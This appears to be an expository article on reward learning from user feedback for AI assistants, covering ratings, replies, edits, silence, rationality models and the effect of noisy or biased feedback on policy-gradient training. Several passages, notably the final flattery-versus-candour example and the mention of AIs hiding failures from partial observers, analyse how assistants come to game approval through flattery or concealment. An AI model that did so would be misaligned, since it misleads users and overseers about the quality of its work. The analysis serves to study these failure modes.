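# Learning from noisy and unintentional user feedback in reinforcement learning

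## Intentional scores, replies and behaviour as sources of reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a number for it and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high number. In a game, the number can be the score. A chat assistant or a coding tool has no score, so its developers must get the number from another source, such as the people who use the product. A few users rate answers, but most don't, and developers can guess from what they say and do next whether the last answer was good.

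A programmer asks an assistant for a function that reads dates out of a file, pastes the resulting forty lines of code into the project, rewrites about half of them, types "thanks anyway" and closes the window. The log shows that the programmer copied the code, so it looked worth trying. The edits show which lines the programmer kept and what they wanted in place of the rest. The "anyway" cancels most of the "thanks". Leaving without asking for a second attempt could mean that the code was close enough or that the programmer had given up on the assistant. The programmer pressed neither the thumbs-up nor the thumbs-down button. The product may also record the time spent reading, the path of the mouse, and whether the programmer comes back the next day.

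These signals conflict, and each is easy to misread. *WildFeedback* (2024), which turns chat logs into training data, counts "thank you" as an expression of satisfaction. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained a small model to read users' reactions. The first version of the model classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with a confidence above 0.9.

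### From a response to an update

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose what to do or say. An assistant's policy is a language model. Given a conversation x, the model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y, and the assistant samples one. Training changes these probabilities.

Training searches for a policy whose responses receive a high average *reward*, a number r(x, y), over the conversations that users start. Anything the reward leaves out has no influence on this search, however much the developers care about it.

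Users react to only a small share of responses, but training may need rewards for many candidate responses that no user ever sees. Developers therefore often build a *reward model*, a second model that predicts the feedback a response would get, and use its predictions as the reward.

A *proxy* is a measurable signal that stands in for the quality the designer cares about. For example, the share of lines that a programmer keeps is an imperfect proxy for good code. A reward model fitted to that share adds a second source of error because it predicts the share imperfectly.

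*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop that joins these parts. The policy produces a response, and the interface records a measurement m, such as a button press or a sentence. A translation step φ turns m into a pair (T, v), where T is the target, the piece of behaviour being judged, and v is a value. These pairs are used to update the reward model, the policy is trained against the reward model, and users then interact with the new policy. φ does almost nothing for a thumbs-up, but for "thanks anyway" it has to be a model itself, for instance a sentiment classifier that returns −1, 0 or +1, and its mistakes enter the reward along with the user's. Somebody also has to decide whether the target of "thanks anyway" is all forty lines or only the twenty that the programmer threw out.

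Some methods do without a reward model. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user demands YES or NO, gets a full sentence and objects: "I said YES or NO only." For each token y_i (a word or part of one) in the original answer, the method computes

log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i),

where o is the user's follow-up and y_<i is the answer up to that point. Training discourages a token that becomes less probable once the model has the complaint in view, and reinforces one that becomes more probable.

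### What the user meant to do

An *intentional score* is an evaluation that the user gives deliberately, such as a star rating, a thumbs up or down, or a choice between two answers shown side by side.

*Conversational feedback* is a reply that the user writes to continue the conversation but that also shows how they received the last answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) follows earlier work in sorting such replies into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out that the answer is wrong, pointing out the error and correcting it, and asking for something that was missing.

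A *behavioural signal* is something the user does without meaning to evaluate, such as clicking, keeping an edit, leaving or looking. Edits count because their purpose is to improve the text, and the log records them only incidentally. According to *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), users of coding and writing assistants typically edit a response to fix its deficiencies. In the exchange about dates, "thanks anyway" is conversational feedback, the rewritten lines and the closed window are behavioural signals, and there is no intentional score.

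The literature more often divides feedback into "explicit" and "implicit", but these words are close to useless without a definition. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, apply "implicit" to a heart reaction, which users of Meta's assistant give by holding a finger on a message and selecting the heart. Liu and colleagues call replies implicit, even ones like "Great job!", whereas *WildFeedback* treats a user's "thank you" as an explicit expression of satisfaction. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) uses "implicit" only for reactions such as facial expressions and tone of voice, and notes that other researchers have used it for withholding feedback and for magnetic signals from the brain.

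Metz and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit feedback by whether the person gives it deliberately. They class a spoken "I was not satisfied with the behavior" as implicit, even though people would rarely say this to a robot by accident. This follows from their formal definition, under which feedback is explicit when φ is trivial and implicit when a statistical model must first interpret the measurement. That distinction is useful for engineering, but it doesn't establish what the person was trying to do.

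Whether feedback is intentional depends on what the user meant to do, not on the channel they used. Someone who types "two out of ten" into the chat is giving a score in a reply, while someone who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down only because the product blocks the next answer until they do is hardly evaluating anything. Metz and several of the same colleagues had already separated intent from form of expression in *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which lists "non-intentional" as a category of intent. The distinction matters for error because people who know they are judging can be kind, strategic or careless about it, whereas someone fixing code is mostly just trying to fix it.

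### How the sources compare

Frequency is the easiest difference to measure. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed about 36,000 messages that 372 Google developers sent to an internal coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs up or down to 0.6% of turns, while a sentiment classifier labelled about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. *WildFeedback* reports conversational feedback in 12.8% of multi-turn conversations. In a sample they labelled by hand, Liu and colleagues found it in more than half of the user messages late in long conversations. These figures differ partly because each team counts different things as feedback. For example, Liu and colleagues count a calmly rephrased request as negative feedback, but a sentiment classifier would miss it.

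| | Intentional scores | Conversational feedback | Behavioural signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Rare: 0.6% of turns for Nam and colleagues | About 8% of turns in the same logs; none where the user writes only once | Potentially every response, if the product records it |
| Delay | Usually seconds, often before the user has tried the answer | Until the next message | A fraction of a second for the mouse, days for a return visit |
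| What the user could know | What a reading of the answer reveals | Whatever has come to light by the time of the reply, often not the real outcome | Much, for an edit made after running the code; little, for a glance |
| Typical error | Only the very pleased or very annoyed respond | Politeness passes for praise, personal wishes for faults | Length, layout and habit drive the behaviour |
| Ease of gaming | High: flattery, or asking for a good rating | High: a warm tone invites warm thanks | Mixed: longer answers raise reading time, but kept code is harder to fake |

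Feedback is *gameable* if a system can raise it without improving quality, by influencing the user or the measurement. The entries on gaming are inferred from how each signal arises, and the ranking could differ between products. The entries on knowledge and typical error are better supported. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, the simulated customers could not see whether the assistant had done their task, and 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures that the customers had thanked it for. Real users also have trouble judging success. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer can be annoyed by a correct answer they do not understand and pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

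A reply can also accurately express what one user wants and still be a poor guide to answering others, who may want something else. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. They used a language model to sort complaints from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

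Behaviour is difficult to interpret because the same act can have several causes. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded people's mouse and gaze positions about ten times a second while they read chatbot answers. The mouse followed the eyes closely on medium and long answers, which readers had to scroll, but only weakly on short ones. A reward model that treated a mouse over the text as a sign of interest would therefore partly measure the length of the answer.

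### Nine dimensions of feedback

Metz and colleagues' framework, based on a survey of 141 papers, classifies feedback more finely than a division by source. Of its nine dimensions, the three closest to the person are *intent* (to evaluate, to instruct, to describe, or nothing in particular), *expression* (explicit or implicit) and *engagement*. Engagement is reactive when the user answers a request and proactive when the user volunteers feedback. The difference matters statistically because designers choose which responses are judged when the system asks, whereas users who volunteer feedback choose the responses from a distribution the designers do not know.

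Another group concerns what the feedback is about. *Target relation* separates a judgement of one response from a comparison between several. *Content level* separates feedback on a particular response from feedback on a feature, such as length, and from remarks about the circumstances of the feedback, such as a user saying they have poor eyesight. *Target actuality* is whether the person observed the behaviour or imagined it.

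The remaining dimensions are relevant to the reward model. *Temporal granularity* is how much behaviour the feedback covers, from a single step to the system's behaviour in general. *Choice set size* is whether the user chooses from two options, several or a continuum. *Exclusivity* is whether the feedback is the only source of reward or one of several.

Under this scheme, a thumbs-down and the programmer's edits differ in almost every respect. The thumbs-down evaluates the whole response and is chosen from two options. The edits are comparisons between new and old lines, apply to particular places in the code, and come from a practically unlimited set of alternatives. They therefore contain more information, but a designer has to do more interpretation to extract it. *Feedback by Design* (2026) similarly criticises thumbs and short replies as sparse, noisy and skewed toward coarse accept-or-reject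 judgements.

The framework also has seven qualities for grading feedback: expressiveness, ease, definiteness, context independence, precision, unbiasedness and informativeness. Together, the dimensions and qualities cover the form of a signal, the effort of giving it and much of what can go wrong in interpreting it. None of them is about gaming, though context independence comes closest because it includes people's tendency to adapt their feedback to the policy they have been watching.

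### Random error, bias and missing feedback

Precision and unbiasedness correspond to two kinds of error that behave very differently in training. Suppose that a user gives response y a score f, and write

f = q(y) + b(y) + e,

where q(y) is the quality of the response, b(y) is *bias*, and e is *random error*, with an average of zero whichever response the user is judging.

A user who means to give four stars but taps three has made a random error. Other users err in the opposite direction, so these errors cancel out over enough users. Bias remains however many users there are, because it systematically favours some responses over others. Liu and colleagues inspected chat logs and found that users tend to praise a model for going along with an improper request. Training on more such conversations would only reinforce that behaviour.

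*Missing feedback* is a judgement that a user could have given but did not. Suppose 1,000 people see an answer and 900 of them are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied users rate it, the developers receive nine thumbs up and ten thumbs down. Each rating is accurate, but fewer than half are positive, even though 90% of users were satisfied. If the silent users were a random sample, their silence would only reduce the amount of data. When silence depends on satisfaction, it also biases the data, and correcting that bias requires an estimate of who stays silent.

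A designer might hope to read the silence itself. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, had volunteers teach an animated dog to chase rats out of a corn field by rewarding and punishing its moves. By their count 125 trainers mostly rewarded good moves and let bad ones pass, 93 responded to both, 6 mostly punished, and 3 seldom did anything. Let ε be the chance that a trainer misjudges a move, μ⁺ the chance of silence after a move the trainer thinks right, and μ⁻ the chance of silence after one the trainer thinks wrong. Then

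P(silence | right move) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻
P(silence | wrong move) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻.

If ε = 0.2 and a trainer always rewards and never punishes (μ⁺ = 0, μ⁻ = 1), silence has a probability of 0.2 after a right move and 0.8 after a wrong one, so it is decent evidence of a mistake. For a trainer who only punishes, the probabilities swap and silence is evidence of success. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence carries no information. A learner that inferred each trainer's habit mastered the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for one that assumed trainers were equally likely to respond to right and wrong moves.

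The instructions given to teachers also matter. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), 26 people judged a Pac-Man player's moves and were silent 30% of the time. On one of the boards, learners that used their judgements averaged 413 points when the teachers were told nothing about silence, 410 when they were told it would count as criticism, and 371 when they were told it would count as approval.

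Users of a commercial assistant have had no such instructions, and few of them think of themselves as teachers. The programmer who closed the window may have had working code or may have given up. When users stay silent, settle for a poor result or leave without comment, Kongsilp's system for interpreting reactions treats the response as unclear and does not learn from it. This caution leaves many reactions unused. One version, which also abstained whenever its confidence was low, judged only 30% of the reactions in its test set.

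## Theory of how a user's choice reveals what the user wants

In the dog-training experiment, silence from one trainer was evidence of a mistake, while silence from another was evidence of success. Loftin and colleagues could learn from silence only because they modeled when each trainer responded. Interpreting any feedback requires such a model, because an action is evidence of what a user wants only if a user who wanted something else would have been less likely to take it.

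In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) gave these models a common form by treating each piece of feedback as a roughly rational choice among the things the person could have done. Their examples come from robotics, where people judge a robot's path through a room, but the same method applies to an assistant's responses.

### From a choice to a belief about reward

The designer first specifies C, the set of options the person chose from. C is explicit if a product shows two answers side by side, but when a user rewrites part of a response, C is implicit and the designer has to guess it.

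A *grounding function* ψ then maps each option to one or more outcomes that the reward function can score. For example, the reward function can't score the sentence "make it shorter", so ψ maps the sentence to the responses that would satisfy it. If there are several, the option gets their average reward.

Finally, the designer assumes that better options are exponentially more likely:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β · E[r(ψ(c′))]),

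where the sum runs over every option c′ in C, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they almost always take the best option. The literature calls such a person *Boltzmann-rational*. Bayes' rule then gives

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, C) · P(r),

so reward functions under which the observed choice was likely gain probability.

| Feedback | Options | Outcome that each option stands for |
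|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Answer A or answer B | The answer itself |
| Star rating | One to five stars | The answer, measured against the user's standard for each number of stars |
| Correction | The original and the versions the user could have written | The resulting text |
| Switching off | Stop, or let it run | What the system has done so far, or everything it was going to do |
| Saying nothing | Stay silent, or object | The answer as it stands, or a repaired answer minus the effort of objecting |

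In the simplest case, a comparison between two options A and B, the rule reduces to P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))), which depends only on the difference in reward.

To learn from star ratings, a designer has to specify what each number of stars means. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes a rating as a number attached to a piece of behaviour and treats every number as standing for that same behaviour. On its own, this gives all five ratings the same reward and therefore the same probability of being chosen. For reward and punishment, Jeon and colleagues let punishment stand for the behaviour that the person had expected. A thumbs-up then means that the response was better than the user expected. By extension, four stars would mean that the response met the user's standard for four stars but not for five. A user who has come to expect more would give the same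 response fewer stars.

How much the designer can infer from a correction depends on the choice of C. If C contains only the original and the edited code, the edit shows that the programmer preferred the new version to the old one. If C contains everything the programmer could have written, the edit is also evidence that the programmer preferred the new version to all of those alternatives. This much stronger conclusion is doubtful if the programmer stopped as soon as the code ran.

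Jeon and colleagues treat the off switch as a choice between two paths for the robot. If the person presses it, the robot stays where it is for the remaining time, and if they don't, it completes its planned path. Not pressing the switch is therefore also a choice, and it is evidence that the person prefers the planned path. Similarly, a user who stops a long answer midway prefers half of it to the whole answer they expected.

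For a user who says nothing to an assistant, the effort of objecting matters too. Let g be the amount by which a repaired answer would improve on the present one, and k the effort of asking for it, in the same units. Then

P(silence) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(g − k))).

With β = 1 and k = 3, the user stays silent with probability 0.95 if the answer needs no repair and 0.88 if a repair would gain one unit, so silence hardly distinguishes the two cases. If objecting took no effort (k = 0), the probabilities would be 0.50 and 0.27, and silence would be modest evidence of a good answer.

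### What one choice is worth

Suppose a designer thinks answer A is equally likely to be one unit of reward better than answer B or one unit worse. A user then chooses A. The probability of this choice is e^β / (1 + e^β) if A is better and 1 / (1 + e^β) if A is worse, so the odds that A is better become e^β to 1. These odds are about 2.7 to 1 if β = 1 and about 148 to 1 if β = 5.

Suppose that users click carelessly and their true β is 1, but the designer assumes it is 5. These users pick the worse answer 27% of the time, whereas the designer expects less than 1%. After a single click on A, the designer is 99% sure that A is better but should be only 73% sure. If six out of ten users choose A, the correct odds that A is better are about 7 to 1, but the designer calculates 22,000 to 1.

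Combining different signals can also make the learner overconfident. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the signals, each with its own β, which assumes that the signals are independent given the reward. If the programmer's "thanks anyway" and the closed window both come from the same bad mood, multiplying their probabilities counts the mood twice.

Researchers often leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or use one value for every type of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, show why overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If a person always chooses the best option, the true reward function remains among the best explanations of their choices at any assumed β. But if they choose an option whose reward is d below the best, the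 probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most exp(−βd). This bound shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, so a single mistake can make the true reward function seem very unlikely.

They also estimated β for each type of feedback by asking people to pursue a known reward and measuring how well they did. The seven participants found it easy to compare paths through a grid but hard to demonstrate one with slippery controls. Fitting β improved learning from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which were already nearly perfect. In simulation, a fitted β also partly compensated for short-sighted choices, but it didn't help with people who overestimated their chances of a good outcome. A low β therefore keeps the learner from becoming too confident in what it infers from people's choices, but it doesn't correct for bias in those choices.

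### When the designer assumes the wrong options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) introduces the problem of a robot that is wrong about which options a person chose from. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because the flashy wrapping catches their eye, and never notices the cheaper, fuller packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper chose between both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

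Researchers tested the effects of a learner being wrong about which options a person had. In small simulated grids, a simulated person demonstrated the best path available to them, and the learner inferred how much the person disliked lava and long walks. The researchers measured regret, the reward lost compared with a learner that knew the person's real options. When the real and assumed sets both contained the best path, leaving out options or adding extra ones made little difference on average, with a mean regret of 0.04 for leaving out options and −0.04 for adding them. The average loss is provably zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each pairing of real and assumed sets is as likely as the same pairing with the two swapped.

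The losses were far greater when the best path was unavailable to the person and the person's real set of options and the learner's assumed set each contained paths missing from the other. Mean regret was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the assumed set contained all the person's real options plus some extra ones. In the worst cases, the person picked the better of two bad paths, while the learner's set contained only that path and better ones. The person seemed to have chosen the worst option on purpose, so the learner inferred that they liked lava. Something similar could happen if a user picks the less wrong of two wrong answers and the designer assumes they also saw the correct one.

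Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large option set, but Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend erring towards a small one. They consider a person who wants a robot arm to carry coffee upright but can't steer it well enough to avoid spilling most of the cup. A learner that counts every possible movement as an option infers that the person wanted to spill the coffee. They prove that if a person always takes the best available option, a learner with too large a set can become certain of the wrong reward, while one with too small a set at worst learns nothing.

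Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers have different cases in mind. Freedman and colleagues found that large sets helped when the person could demonstrate the best path, which the coffee drinker can't. The contents of a small set also matter. Jonnavittula and Losey fill theirs with noisier and simpler versions of the demonstration, which spill even more coffee, so the demonstration looks like an attempt to keep the cup upright. In a study with ten people steering a robot arm, this recovered their goals more accurately than assuming they could have made any movement. Still, neither large nor small sets are safe in every case. In the simulations by Freedman and colleagues, sets that were too small tended to make the learner overconfident. When a user edits an assistant's answer, the safest alternative to include is probably the original text, since the user could have kept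 it.

### When the designer misjudges what the user believes

People also choose badly because they are short-sighted or mistaken about what will happen next. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that treating such people as Boltzmann-rational harmed reward inference much more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to enter their plan. A learner that assumes they have full foresight infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

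No designer will have a perfect model of users, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result is that, if actions are continuous, then for any set of observations there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the designer assumes, but whose reward function the designer gets badly wrong. The proof changes the person's behaviour only in a tiny interval around each observed action, which hardly affects their behaviour overall, but all the data fall inside those intervals. Real people are unlikely to differ from the designer's model in this way.

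The optimistic result assumes that choice probabilities vary smoothly with the reward, in a technical sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding can't make them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person,

where c measures the strength of the log-concavity and the model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real and assumed behaviour. Halving the model's error halves the bound. Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with ten people playing a game in which they had to land a spacecraft. The players failed to allow properly for gravity and often crashed. As the researchers moved the assumed player from a near-perfect pilot towards the real ones, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate.

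This is encouraging, but the bound applies to the reward function, not to the policy trained on it. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show how a small error in the reward can produce the worst possible policy. Their example has three states: a waiting state with reward 0, an unpleasant step with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward M. The system must pass through the unpleasant step to reach the goal, and afterwards it returns to the waiting state for a long time. Suppose that M is 20, the wait lasts about 100 steps, and the learned reward is correct except that it gives the unpleasant step +1, because people like seeing the system get that far. Cycling through the three states then earns about 0.2 per step in learned reward, while staying at the unpleasant step earns 1, so the trained system stays there for ever.

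A chat assistant could fail in a similar way. Users may approve of a clarifying question because they expect it to lead to a better answer, and a reward model that gives the question itself a high reward could train the assistant to keep asking. Marklund and colleagues prove that the standard method of learning from comparisons can make this mistake because it assumes that people judge only the behaviour they see. If people also consider what they expect to happen next, and each comparison covers a single step, the method learns those expectations instead of the reward.

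Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, had already proposed a way to separate the two. They suppose that a person scores a segment of behaviour by adding up its rewards and then adding V(s_T), the future reward they expect from the state s_T in which the segment ends. V may be completely wrong. Their theorem needs two assumptions:

1. Some reward function represents the person's preferences between whole futures, including uncertain ones.
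2. The person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They imagine every future by the same rules, under which the starting point makes no difference to how often each state occurs in the long run.

Under these assumptions, some pair (r, V) accounts for all the person's preferences between segments, and the r in any such pair also ranks whole futures correctly. The false beliefs end up in V, which the designer can discard.

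In a simulation, two people both wanted a robot to reach the corner of a five-by-five grid, but one wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and come back through the opposite one. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both segments ended in the same state, because V then cancels out.

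The theorem does not cover every kind of false belief. Marklund and Van Roy show that their method fails too if people judge each action by how far it falls short of the one they believe is best, and those beliefs are mistaken. Marklund and Van Roy also assume that people can see what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies people who see only part of what the system did, and whose feedback can therefore reward it for hiding its failures. Users of a coding assistant are commonly in this position, because they often read its summary and not every change.

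### How much ambiguity each kind of feedback leaves

Even perfect feedback can be consistent with many reward functions. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare how much ambiguity different kinds of feedback leave. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as path length and contact with lava, and that people never make mistakes (an infinite β). Each preference then rules out every set of weights that would reverse it. They measure the ambiguity by the volume of the sets that remain.

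They prove that, with unlimited feedback of a single kind, comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity about what the user wants than demonstrations, corrections, or emergency stops do. This is because comparisons can rank any two paths, whereas a demonstration or correction only ranks paths with the same starting point, and an emergency stop only compares a path with its own continuation.

The result is less favourable to side-by-side ratings than it seems, because the proofs rely on comparing answers to different requests, and a product that shows two answers to the same request never does this. The ranking also changes when feedback is scarce. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations left the least ambiguity, because each one is implicitly preferred to many alternatives. In a simulated lava world with randomly chosen questions, emergency stops were more informative than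 comparisons, because people pressed stop just before the lava, while random pairs of paths seldom differed in how much lava they touched.

Assuming that feedback is error-free also affects which type of feedback seems most informative. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative when people were very reliable, but comparisons were more informative when people made many mistakes. A careless demonstrator can take any of a huge number of uninformative paths, whereas a comparison offers only two options, which the designer can choose to be informative.

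Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited, error-free feedback from one environment can leave ambiguity that only a different environment would resolve. For instance, if every request in a log calls for a short answer, the log can't show how users would trade length against completeness in a long answer.

### Behaviour that is not a choice about the system

The most basic objection to this theory is that much unintentional behaviour isn't a choice about the system. For example, a programmer may close the system's window because a meeting is starting. Treating this as a choice between a good answer and a bad one would attribute a judgement to the programmer that they didn't make.

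The theory doesn't require people to intend to communicate, so part of the objection rests on a misunderstanding. Jeon and colleagues give the example of shoes lined up at an entrance. Whoever arranged them wasn't addressing the robot, but the effort still shows how they like the hall to look. The programmer's edits are evidence in the same way. A choice is evidence if the person was pursuing something the reward function is supposed to describe and the result depended on what they chose.

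The theory can also allow for decisions to stay or leave that have nothing to do with the answer. Suppose that 10% of decisions depend on the answer's quality, with β = 5, and that the other 90% have unrelated causes and are equally likely to go either way. With the same two hypotheses as before, one unit better or one unit worse, a departure now shifts the odds towards a bad answer by only about 1.2 to 1, instead of 148 to 1. This weak signal is still usable in large quantities if the other causes are unrelated to the answer. But if users are more likely to have to leave for a meeting while reading a long answer, the departures will count against length, and no value of β will correct that.

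Gaze and facial reactions fit the theory least well, because people mostly don't choose them from a set of options to bring about an outcome. Jeon and colleagues accept that their formalism won't apply to all types of feedback. A designer can still use Bayes' rule for such signals by estimating directly how often each reaction follows good and bad responses. This requires responses whose quality is already known, and the estimates may not hold for other users or tasks.

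## Theory of what random error, bias and imperfect correlation do to learning

Random error and bias affect training differently because of the way reinforcement learning turns rewards into changes in the policy.

### Random error and the policy gradient

The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, samples a response y to a conversation x, obtains a reward r(x, y) and moves the policy's parameters by an amount proportional to

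r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x).

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that increases the probability of y fastest. The average of these steps over the policy's responses is the *policy gradient*, the direction that increases the average reward fastest.

Suppose users report r + e instead of r, where e is random error that averages zero for each response. Each step then contains an extra term, e · ∇ log π(y | x). Since ∇ log π(y | x) is fixed for a given response, the extra term also averages zero for each response, and therefore across all responses. The expected step is the same as with perfect feedback.

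An error that is the same for every response also disappears from the average step, so only differences in error between responses can change that step. If all users give one star too many, the extra star adds Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) to the average step. That sum is zero because it is the gradient of Σ π(y | x), which always equals 1.

Random error makes each learning step less reliable. For example, a policy might choose with equal probability between a good response, with reward 1, and a bad one, with reward 0. If a single number (the log-odds of the good response) controls the choice, the average step is 0.25 and its variance is 0.0625. Estimating the average step with a standard error of 10% of its value takes 100 responses. If the feedback also contains random error with a standard deviation of 2, the variance rises to 1.0625 and reaching the same precision takes 1,700 responses.

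Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a general version of this result. For tasks with a single step, random error adds at most σ²W²/K to the variance of the estimated gradient, where K is the number of sampled responses, σ² the variance of the error and W² the average squared length of ∇ log π. Bias behaves differently. If B is the average bias of the policy's responses, the expected squared distance between the estimated and the correct gradient is

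(variance of one estimate) / K + ‖∇B‖².

Collecting more responses shrinks the variance term but leaves ‖∇B‖² as it is.

A designer with a fixed budget can use the same bound to choose between many cheap, noisy ratings and fewer careful ones. If a rating that costs c has error variance σ²(c), the extra variance is proportional to c · σ²(c). Careful ratings are better if doubling the price more than halves the error variance. Having three people rate the same answer leaves c · σ²(c) unchanged, because it triples the cost and cuts the error variance to a third. Having them rate three different answers is better, because it also reduces the variance from sampling few answers.

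### Flipped approval

A thumbs-up can't be slightly wrong in the way a star rating can. Let q be the probability that a response is good, FP the false-positive rate and FN the false-negative rate. Then

expected feedback = (1 − FN) · q + FP · (1 − q) = FP + (1 − FP − FN) · q.

These errors do not average zero, because feedback on a good response can only be too low and feedback on a bad one only too high. If FP and FN are the same for all responses, though, they do limited harm. The constant FP drops out of the gradient, and what remains is the true quality multiplied by

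J = 1 − FP − FN.

J is Youden's index, the chance that a good response earns approval minus the chance that a bad one does. When J is 1, the feedback is perfect. When J is 0, approval carries no information, and when J is negative, bad responses earn approval more often than good ones. A designer who knows both error rates can solve the formula for q if J isn't zero.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does over a whole course of training with an algorithm called GRPO. For each problem, the model makes several attempts. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If p is the probability of a bad answer, η the learning rate and σ(p) the standard deviation of the flawed rewards, then in the simplest case

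dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)².

Every factor other than J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. Bad answers gradually disappear if J is positive and replace the good ones if it is negative. If J is zero, the policy only drifts randomly. A small positive J slows learning without changing the final result, and as a rule of thumb, a J of 0.5 doubles the number of steps.

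To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems with unit tests, treated the test results as the truth, and flipped them at chosen rates. They trained the model five times at each setting, for 1,410 steps, and measured the share of 594 other problems it solved on the first attempt, which was about 12.8% before training.

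| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The reversal at zero matched the prediction. The collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly severe for a J so close to zero, and Rad and colleagues suspect a side effect contributed. As the model got worse, it may have written longer answers, and the training software gave no reward to answers over the length limit, which would have lowered the effective J further.

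J alone does not determine how much damage errors do, since false positives did more damage than false negatives in the two settings with a J of 0.3. Rad and colleagues connect this to the final stage of learning, but at that stage their equation favours the setting without false negatives, which did worse. The early stage explains the difference better. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, the setting without false positives rewards only 4% of attempts, so σ(p) is about 0.19. The other setting rewards 74% of attempts, so σ(p) is about 0.44. Dividing by the smaller σ(p) makes learning more than twice as fast in the setting without false positives.

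After 1,410 steps the noisier runs were still behind, so the experiment doesn't show whether noisy and clean rewards eventually lead to the same accuracy. The prediction also assumes that training has no penalty for moving away from the original policy, though developers often add one. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, p settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. That point depends on J, so errors in the feedback lower the final quality as well as the speed of learning.

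### Error rates that differ between answers

The formula is much less reassuring when users make different mistakes about different kinds of answer. Imagine an assistant that can answer a hard question candidly or flatteringly. Its candid answers are right 80% of the time and its flattering ones 60%. If FP is 0.10 and FN is 0.20 for both, the expected approval is

candid: 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.66
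flattering: 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.52.

The better answer is still rated higher, but the gap has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.14. A designer would need about 2.4 times as many ratings to detect the difference with the same confidence.

Now let flattery affect the users' judgement. They approve of only 5% of wrong candid answers and miss 40% of right ones, whereas they approve of half the wrong flattering answers and miss only 10% of the right ones. Then

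candid: 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.49
flattering: 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.74.

Training now favours the worse answer, and collecting more ratings makes this outcome more certain. Even a flattering answer that was never right would get an approval of 0.50, slightly more than the candid answer.

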